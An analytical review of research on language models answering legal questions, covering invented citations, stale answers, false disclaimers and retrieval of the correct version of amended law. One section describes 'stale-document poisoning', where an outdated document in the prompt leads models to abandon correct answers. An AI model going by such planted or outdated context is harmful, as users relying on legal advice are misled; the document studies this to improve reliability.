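A notice works well for one event that many users will ask about, but it doesn't scale to legislation. The notice about the export controls is about 140 words long. Germany's Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, which let tenants object to a termination by email, has 74 articles. A notice of that length for each article would add more than 10,000 words to every conversation. A system that fetches only the relevant provision avoids this, but it depends on the model or the app to search when it should.

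Anthropic also has to keep each notice up to date. If the Department of Commerce imposed new controls and Anthropic didn't revise the notice, Claude would still say the earlier controls had ended, and it would have more reason to be confident than if it had relied on memory. The reminder that things may have changed reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The published prompts also don't apply to the API, through which other companies build products on Claude. A firm that offers a legal chatbot this way has to write its own rules about recent law. Researchers who use the API test Claude without Anthropic's app instructions, unless they add them. As of September 2026, Anthropic hadn't published the prompts for its coding tool Claude Code or its office assistant Claude Cowork, according to Willison (2026).

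Published prompts help explain a model's mistakes, even when the set is incomplete. If OpenAI had published the prompt for GPT-5.5, the users in *Stealth Model Swap?* could have checked whether the model's wrong cutoff date came from the prompt.

Researchers could also use the API to measure the effect of Anthropic's instructions. They could ask Opus 5 about the suspension with no system prompt, with only the cutoff rules, and with both the cutoff rules and the notice. They should include real laws adopted after May 2026 and invented ones, because an instruction that stops a model from denying real laws may also make it more likely to accept invented ones.

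## Invented legal citations compared with false disclaimers

Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 tells the model not to guess names or figures, but language models often guess them when a user asks for a legal authority. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on random US federal court cases and found that they answered falsely between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Those models are long obsolete, and in newer studies the rate depends heavily on the model, the kind of authority and who chooses it.

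### How often models invent authorities

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. Each version had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as invented if no such case existed, or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, for example, but that reference leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

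The GPT-3.5 versions invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase. These figures are lower bounds, because a real case that doesn't support the argument still counts as valid.

The versions wrote about eleven citations per document on average. If errors were independent, 13% of such documents would contain at least one invented citation at an error rate of 1.23%, and 53% would at a rate of 6.57%. Errors probably cluster, so the real shares are likely lower, but newer versions write more citations per document than older ones.

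When writing a draft, a model can choose to cite only cases it remembers. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) removed that choice. It tested 21 models without search on 23,646 items built from 1,000 American court opinions. In the hardest tasks, a model reads a lawyer's question based on one opinion and must list the authorities the court cited, with volume, reporter and page. No model scored above 7 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing citations.

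The models didn't necessarily invent the other 93%. One question concerns a passenger in a car that police in New Jersey searched without a warrant. Many real cases are relevant, but only those cited in a single opinion count as correct. Chen and colleagues also limited most answers to 400 tokens, which lowers scores, but not enough to explain the results. If a court cited 40 cases and the model had room for only 20, it would still score 67 if all 20 were correct.

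Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate" of 89 to 99.8%, which is the share of low-scoring answers that name a specific authority instead of declining. The rate therefore counts answers that name real cases the court didn't cite. Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into invented and real cases, but the paper gives no counts. The models were also prompted to list citations directly. The benchmark is good evidence that models rarely decline under such a prompt, but it doesn't measure how often they invent citations.

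Chen and colleagues conclude that models check citations better than they recall them, but their checking scores are weak evidence for this. In one task, the model has to spot a wrong volume, page or reporter. A model that always claimed an error and never corrected it would score 40, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48. In the published example of another task, the model is given the name of a Utah estate case and has to say whether a Kansas hospital case supports the same point. It could reject the Kansas case by comparing the two names, without remembering either decision.

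Models seem to invent statutes much less often than cases. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, collected 189 essay answers from GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. A law graduate checked every authority the models mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 were false (66.9%), compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%).

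"False" is broader than "invented" here because it includes misquotations of real authorities. A quotation from the earlier text of an amended article would presumably count too, though it was once accurate. The totals also depend heavily on o3, which made 60% of all mentions of authorities and 80% of the false ones. When the prompt contained only the exam question, o3 mentioned 32 authorities per answer and got 35% of them wrong, while GPT-4o mentioned five and got 12% wrong. A low rate of false citations doesn't make an answer good, though. Legal experts gave o3's answers 30 out of 100 and GPT-4o's 16.

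Repetition in the training data could explain why models invent precedents more often than statutes. Textbooks and judgments repeat the number of an important article thousands of times, while most court decisions get few mentions. Curran and colleagues tested models on everyday legal problems, which mostly led them to cite legislation, and hardly ever found a non-existent law. Many questions about new law concern statutes, so the rates for case law probably overstate how often a model would invent an amending act. Those rates may be a poor guide to errors in section numbers, which a model can get wrong even when the act is real.

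### Non-existent articles, wrong articles and wrong paragraphs

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, sort the errors of legal AI agents into 27 categories, using Chinese law. Three of the categories separate citation errors that need different checks:

- Source fabrication: the model cites Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles.
- Citation–content misapplication: the model cites Article 1062 for joint marital debts, but that article governs joint marital property.
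- Granularity error: the model cites the second paragraph of Article 142 when the rule is in the first.

A reader can catch the first error from the table of contents, the second by reading the article, and the third only by reading it closely. The agents in this benchmark had search tools and still made at least one error in 89% or more of their runs. That figure can't be used as a rate of invented citations, because it covers all 27 error categories and the questions were deliberately chosen to be hard.

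Software that checks citations has similar trouble with small errors. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web. The model found all the non-existent citations and 97.1% of those with mismatched names, but only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. They explain that free databases often leave out official page numbers.

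The perfect result for non-existent citations may not carry over to real filings, because the researchers created these citations by inserting implausible numbers. GPT-5 found 82.8% of all the planted errors, but its F1 score of 60.5% implies that only about 48% of its warnings were correct. Some of the other warnings may still have been useful, since the system also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs.

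None of Zhou and colleagues' 27 categories is for outdated law. Suppose Norland repealed section 40 of its Tenancies Act in 2019, and a model still cites it. Someone who checks only the current text will find no section 40 and may conclude that the model invented it. A checker has to search earlier versions as well to establish that a provision never existed.

### The 21-day deposit rule

In one of Curran and colleagues' published examples, an amendment made a correct citation look wrong. Asked how long a landlord in Los Angeles could keep a tenant's deposit, the model answered 21 days after the tenant leaves and cited section 1950.5(g)(1) of the California Civil Code. The lawyers who graded the answer found the rule in (h)(1) and something irrelevant in (g)(1), so they marked the citation as a minor error.

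The 21-day deposit deadline used to be in subdivision (g)(1). The California Legislature's *AB12* (2023) puts a tenant's right to an initial inspection in subdivision (f), followed by the deposit deadline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee still placed the inspection rule in (f) in its 2024 analysis of another deposit bill.

That bill became the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2801* (2024), which the governor approved on 19 September. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 611* (2023) became law the same day and also amended section 1950.5. According to the NLIHC, an American housing advocacy group, both took effect on 1 January 2025. *SB 611* includes a clause that adopts *AB 2801*'s changes to the section if both bills pass and *SB 611* is enacted last. *SB 611* has the higher chapter number (287 against 280), so the combined text probably took effect.

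Assembly Bill 2801 is the more likely cause of the new lettering. According to a copy of the act on Vote Smart's website, it newly requires landlords to photograph the unit. If the legislature put this requirement in a new subdivision after the inspection rule, the deposit deadline would have moved from (g) to (h). But Senate Bill 611 also added deposit rules, so this isn't certain.

Curran and colleagues tested the models in late 2024, when (g)(1) was still the correct citation. The lawyers evidently checked the answer against the text that took effect in January, in which the rule had moved to the next subdivision. The citation was therefore outdated by the time they graded it, but the model hadn't invented it. The 21-day period didn't change, so the tenant would still have got the right number and found the rule one subdivision later.

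In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, this would be a granularity error, the same as if the model had misremembered the letter. A grader could tell the two apart only by checking the section's earlier text. Some of the other 63 minor errors for Los Angeles, and some of those for London and Sydney, may have the same cause. A fair grader would record the date of each answer and compare the answer with the law in force that day. Even (h)(1) may not be permanent, because the legislature amended the section again in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB414*, 2025).

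### Familiar names and the default refusal

Research on people's names suggests why a model might invent a legal authority in one case and decline to answer in another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that features leading to a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them and the model answers.

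For instance, when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. But when they switched on the "known answer" features, or suppressed the "unknown name" or "can't answer" ones, the model claimed fairly consistently that Batkin played chess. The features therefore help determine whether the model answers.

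A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. Researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to reply "Unknown". It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. They attribute the error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

Legal citations could go wrong in the same way. The California Civil Code appears in thousands of training documents, so its name is familiar to a model even if the model can't recall which section contains a rule. Once the model starts to answer, it has to produce some number. This would fit Curran and colleagues' finding that models usually cite a real law but get the section or its content wrong. This explanation is an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't study statutes.

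A false disclaimer could be the opposite failure. If the name of a new act is too unfamiliar to suppress the default refusal, the model may say that it doesn't know the rule even though its weights contain the answer. This is a further inference. The interventions show that the features can make the model answer when it has nothing to base an answer on, but not that weak familiarity causes the false disclaimers users see in Claude or any other company's model.

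GPT-5's behaviour also counts against a simple version of this explanation. It falsely disclaimed knowledge about companies as familiar as Chevron, and declaring an earlier date removed nearly all of its claims to know an outcome, even though the names in the questions stayed the same. If GPT-5 has a similar mechanism, it must respond to the kind of fact and the date as well as the name. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

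An experiment on an open model could test the link. Researchers would look for "can't answer" features and suppress them while the model answered questions about amendments. Some would be amendments the model claims not to know but can state when it has to answer, and others would be amendments passed after its training ended. If suppression produced correct answers for the first group and invented ones for the second, the default refusal would be a cause of false disclaimers. If it produced invented answers for both, removing the refusal wouldn't be enough to recover what the model knows.

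### How the errors differ

The table compares a fabricated citation with a stale answer and a false disclaimer. An asterisk marks a cell based on reasoning rather than measurement.

| | Fabricated citation | Stale answer | False disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is false | The claim that the authority exists | The claim that the rule is in force | The claim not to know the answer |
| Which check exposes it | A search for the authority, including repealed law | A comparison with the version in force on the date of the facts | Making the model answer, several times if possible |
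| What repeated answers show | The invented reference often changes* | The same old rule may come back every time* | The model may repeat the disclaimer but settle on the correct answer when it has to choose* |
| What retrieval repairs | It gives the model real authorities to cite. With the relevant statutes in the prompt, o3's false references fell from 35% to 23% in the study by Choi and colleagues. | It supplies the current rule if it finds the right version. In the German study, date-filtered retrieval made wrong conclusions much rarer. | It supplies the missing answer, but doesn't improve the model's judgment of its own memory* |
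| What harm follows | Courts sanction the people who file the document and spend time checking it | Someone follows a rule that no longer applies* | Someone goes without a correct answer or pays for advice they didn't need* |

Curran and colleagues measured consistency, but hardly any of the errors they found involved a non-existent law, so the table cell on repeated answers for fabricated citations still needs its asterisk. A model could also learn an invented case from a website that repeats it, and then cite it every time.

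Fabricated citations are the easiest of these errors to count, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists. Liu and colleagues have identified more than 1,000 court filings that contain them. An outdated answer is harder to spot because it cites a real provision. A false disclaimer has no citation to check, so a tenant who reads "I don't know" has no reason to suspect that the model could have given the notice period. No court will see the exchange either, so the lack of a similar count for false disclaimers doesn't show that they are rarer or less harmful.

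Measures against fabricated citations can also produce disclaimers. Chen and colleagues told three small open models that if they were unsure of a citation, they should admit they couldn't verify it and explain the legal issue without one, rather than guess. Llama 3.1 8B then declined in 37% of its answers, up from none. Qwen3-14B went from 10% to 30%, and Mistral 7B from none to 2%. No model got more than 0.1% of answers right under either prompt, so almost all of the new disclaimers were probably justified.

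The same instruction could do more harm with a model such as GPT-5, which already wrongly claims not to know many facts and might then do so more often.

Chen and colleagues' wording avoids one source of false disclaimers because it lets the model discuss the law without giving a reference. A model may recall that Norland's notice period is 60 days but not which section sets it. It can then give the number and state that it can't identify the section, instead of declining the whole question.

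## Retrieval when the law has several versions

Suppose the Norland tenant who got notice on 1 September 2025 asks a model that can search the web. To answer from documents, the model has to decide to search, find section 12 of the Tenancies Act, pick the version in force on that day, and use that version's 60 days instead of the 30 the model may remember. Researchers have measured errors at each of these steps, but mostly in separate tests, some of which don't involve law.

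### Deciding to search

A developer can tell a model when to search, as Anthropic does in some of its system prompts, but the model still has to recognise which questions need a search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as who currently runs a company. The prompts didn't suggest searching, and each model could search at most twice. The paper first appeared in November 2025, but its current figures come from August 2026.

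For comparison, Kale also built a system that ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the first two results. The last column of the table shows how the models did with it.

| Model | Share of questions searched | Questions not searched | Correct with built-in search | Correct with a search every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 36 | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 26 | 61% | 85% |
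| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23 | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 18 | 66% | 88% |

By design, the models could have learned only the old answers, so every answer without a search was wrong. Missed searches account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of each model's errors.

GPT-5's 23 missed questions don't fully explain why the second system did better. If GPT-5 had searched for them and got them all right, its accuracy would have risen by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 20-point gap.

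Models may more often fail to run a needed search when the question is about law. Kale's questions used the present tense and words such as "currently", which hint that the answer may have changed. A tenant who asks how many days' notice a landlord must give offers no such hint.

### Finding the right document

Two annotators sorted a sample of the errors that models made after searching. For GPT-5-mini and the two Claude models, 39 to 45% of these errors came from a badly worded search, 40 to 48% from outdated or inadequate sources, and 11 to 16% from misreading a good source. (GPT-5's published shares add up to more than 100%.)

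Two of Kale's examples, from a separate set of questions about the past, show how a search can lead a model to information from the wrong period. When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named someone who held the post later. When asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, it included the year in its search but relied on a 1975 newspaper article and named the country's first president. A search for Norland's notice period could fail in the same ways, by returning today's rule for an old notice or an old advice page for a new one.

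Commercial legal databases exclude most unreliable web pages, but they have to keep superseded law because lawyers need it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford team tested legal research products that use retrieval. One of them gave the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. *Casey* is a real case on the right subject, so a search by topic will find it.

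Such products still make many mistakes. Two of them scored below 65% in Afane and colleagues' newer test on state unemployment insurance. That test didn't cover overruled cases, so it can't show whether this kind of error has become rarer.

### What the wrong version costs

In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured what happens when a model reads the right section in the wrong version. Of the 156,650 Thai court decisions they checked, 51% cite at least one provision that has since changed or no longer exists. They then built 1,670 test items from decisions of three courts. For each section a court relied on, the benchmark stores the text in force on the day of the decision and the text in force on 1 September 2026, if any.

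One item concerns a woman who had voluntarily joined Thailand's social security scheme and died of causes unrelated to work. She had no spouse, children or living parents, and hadn't named a beneficiary. Her sister claimed a death grant and the lump sum from the old-age fund, but the Social Security Office refused both. The sister sued, arguing that the contributions were savings that passed to her as an heir, and the labour court agreed about the lump sum. The task is to determine whether the court's ruling was correct, and why.

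In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled that siblings couldn't receive the lump sum. Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act listed the eligible heirs, and siblings weren't among them. The fund couldn't pay anyone else, even if none of the listed heirs existed. The legislature later added a paragraph that gives the money to full siblings first when there are no listed heirs. In the paper's example, a model gives the same answer as the court when it reads the 2014 text and the opposite answer when it reads the current text.

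Three language models grade each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale, which combines the verdict with the quality of the reasoning. The median of the three grades is the answer's final score.

| Reasoning | Points if the verdict matches the court's | Points if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
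| Very good | 9–10 | – |

In the sister's case, reading the current text can therefore reduce a well-argued answer from 7 or 8 points to 4 at most.

Thirteen open-weight models answered every item three times in each of several settings. In two settings, the models received the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. In two others, the models had to search for the sections in an index of either historical or current texts. The table shows how many points the average score rose when the historical text replaced the current one.

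| | Amended provisions (759 items) | Repealed provisions (424 items) | Unchanged provisions (487 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections supplied | +0.25 | +0.79 | +0.01 |
| Model searches for them | +0.11 | +0.47 | −0.02 |

The figures for repealed provisions mostly measure the effect of having no text, because the current code no longer contains the rule. The average for amended provisions combines two groups. Using the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points on the 428 items where the amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them on the 331 items where it had changed only the wording.

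These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, and the sister's case is unusual because changing the version of the law reverses the outcome. With the historical text, the share of verdicts that matched the court's rose only from 57.6% to 59.2% on amended provisions and from 53.9% to 58.4% on repealed ones. Most of the gain in score came from better reasoning in answers that reached the right verdict.

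Checking section numbers won't reveal the problem either, since the old and new texts usually have the same number. On items where the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version of the law.

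In the search settings, four of the 13 models rarely or never used the search tool, and the historical index changed their scores by at most 0.05 points. The other nine gained an average of 0.17 points on amended provisions and 0.69 on repealed ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.92 when they received the right sections directly. The search tool limited these gains because even the historical index found the court's sections only 48% of the time, versus 40% for the current index.

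The test also made choosing a date easier than it would be for a real user. The software filtered the historical index by the date of the court's decision, so the models never had to work out which date mattered. The decision date can select the wrong text if the law changed between the events and the decision, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the cited laws were no longer in force on that date. A tenant asking about a notice has no decision date. The filter that Prior and colleagues built for German law takes a date from the question instead, but it can pick the wrong one.

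### When nobody has published the right version

A date filter needs a dated text of every provision, but many places publish only the original law and the acts that amend it. A language model could try to assemble the missing versions by applying each amendment to the older text. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, cite a 2025 study by Prior and others that tested this. The assembled text exactly matched the correct text in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% of those with a chain of amendments.

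If each amendment had an independent 50% chance of coming out exactly right, two in a row would succeed 25% of the time and three 12.5%. The 21% is therefore about what we would expect if errors accumulate over short chains. Exact match is a strict standard that counts one misplaced comma as a failure, so the share of texts that state a wrong rule is probably lower than the share that fail. But users can't tell whether an error is a misplaced comma or a wrong deadline without comparing the text with the official acts.

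A filter also needs a complete record of which text replaced which. Shah and colleagues tested how an incomplete record affects a language model that checks another model's citations. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. Each checking model saw the title, date and abstract of the old and new standards, and an answer that cited the old one after it had been replaced. They then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old standards as still in force.

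| Checking model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The models also caught fewer errors when the record contained only "no replacement recorded", which was true. When warned that the record might be incomplete, the first three models caught most of the errors it had caused them to miss, but they also wrongly flagged more standards that were still valid.

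Internet standards are simpler than statutes because one document usually replaces another as a whole, but the same danger exists in law. If Norland's legal database is a month behind the gazette, a model that would have found the amendment by comparing the two texts may rely on the database instead and approve the old notice period.

### Documents that overturn a correct answer

A model may trust a genuine but outdated document over what it correctly remembers. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this on 317 rules and recommendations that official sources had reversed, 100 of them in law. They give the example of *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the US Supreme Court ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under *Chevron*. A model that relies on an older guide to *Chevron* will get today's law wrong.

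They first asked each question without documents and kept only the ones the model answered correctly. They then added an outdated document and calculated

P = (correct answers that became wrong) / (answers correct without documents).

With no instruction to trust the document, P was 30% for Llama and 37% for Qwen. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, P rose to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Across the four subjects and four open models, P under this instruction ranged from 17% to 91%. It was lowest for software and highest for medicine, but still substantial in law. Newer models are also vulnerable. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

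Developers of legal products have a good reason to instruct models to answer only from the supplied texts, because this should reduce invented citations. But if the supplied text is out of date, the instruction also makes the model more likely to repeat the old law.

A second experiment used 50 reversals whose exact dates were known from official sources. The models read the same old document twice, once with a question about a time when the rule was valid and once with a question about a later time. The dates alone changed their answers little. When the prompt also gave the date the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

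This suggests that a legal retrieval system that finds Norland's old section 12 should add "in force until 30 June 2025" to the text. Ranking newer documents higher helped less, reducing the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. In law, it could also do harm, because a question about a notice from 2024 needs the older text.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and give a remembered answer instead of the correct one in the document. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about customs law in Bangladesh. It reports that the models often followed a confident answer from memory over the official text in the prompt. The models were also poor at rejecting a wrong text. In a task where the prompt began with a misleading statement of the rule from another version of the law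 and the model had to answer from the correct version, accuracy reached only 26.7%.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The documents in Ahmed and colleagues' test each support one clear recommendation, while the customs texts mix Bangla and English and often put rates in tables. A model may use whichever source makes an answer easiest to find. If so, it would follow a plain document even when it is outdated, and rely on memory when the document is hard to read. Neither study tests this explanation.

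### When memory is the safer source

Answering from memory is safer than searching when the model has learned the current rule and the available documents are outdated or undated. But a model usually can't detect this situation in advance, and the evidence favours searching even for facts it could have learned. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of Kale's 783 questions about the past. Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 correct answers wrong.

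Results on the Thai benchmark are similar for law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 33 models answer 500 items in three ways: from memory, with a search of the historical index, and with the court's sections supplied. The table shows average scores for five of the models.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
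| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 |

With access to a search tool, 27 models scored higher and six scored slightly lower. Four of those six, including Qwen3-8B, never used the tool, so their losses aren't evidence that reading documents lowers scores.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did with search, so a strong model's memory can be a better source than a weaker model's search. None of the 6,157 sections Claude Fable 5.1 cited from memory was invented, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1's score may be inflated, though, because the court decisions are public and the model could have learned some of them in training. It would not have that advantage with an amendment passed last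 month.

Retrieval is the safer source for recent amendments, exact figures and citations, and little-known local rules, if the system can find the version in force on the right date. Memory is still useful as a check. If a model remembers 60 days and finds a page that gives 30, it should look up when each rule applied rather than choose the one that seems more reliable.

Users need to know whether an answer came from a document or from memory, because they have to check different things in each case. For an answer from a document, they need the provision, when that text was in force, and the date the model assumed for the facts. For an answer from memory, they need to know that nobody has compared it with the current text. After a search, the model could tell the Norland tenant, "Sixty days, under section 12 as in force since 1 July 2025, assuming you received the notice on 1 September."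 Without a search, it could say, "Sixty days, as far as I remember, but I haven't checked the current Act."

A confidence rating can't replace this information. When Kale switched search on, the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy widened. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 0.08 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The app should also show its own record of the searches and the documents they returned, so that users don't have to rely on the model's account. The record can't prove that the model used a document, since the model may search and still answer from memory, but the tenant can open the cited text and check whether it says 60 days.
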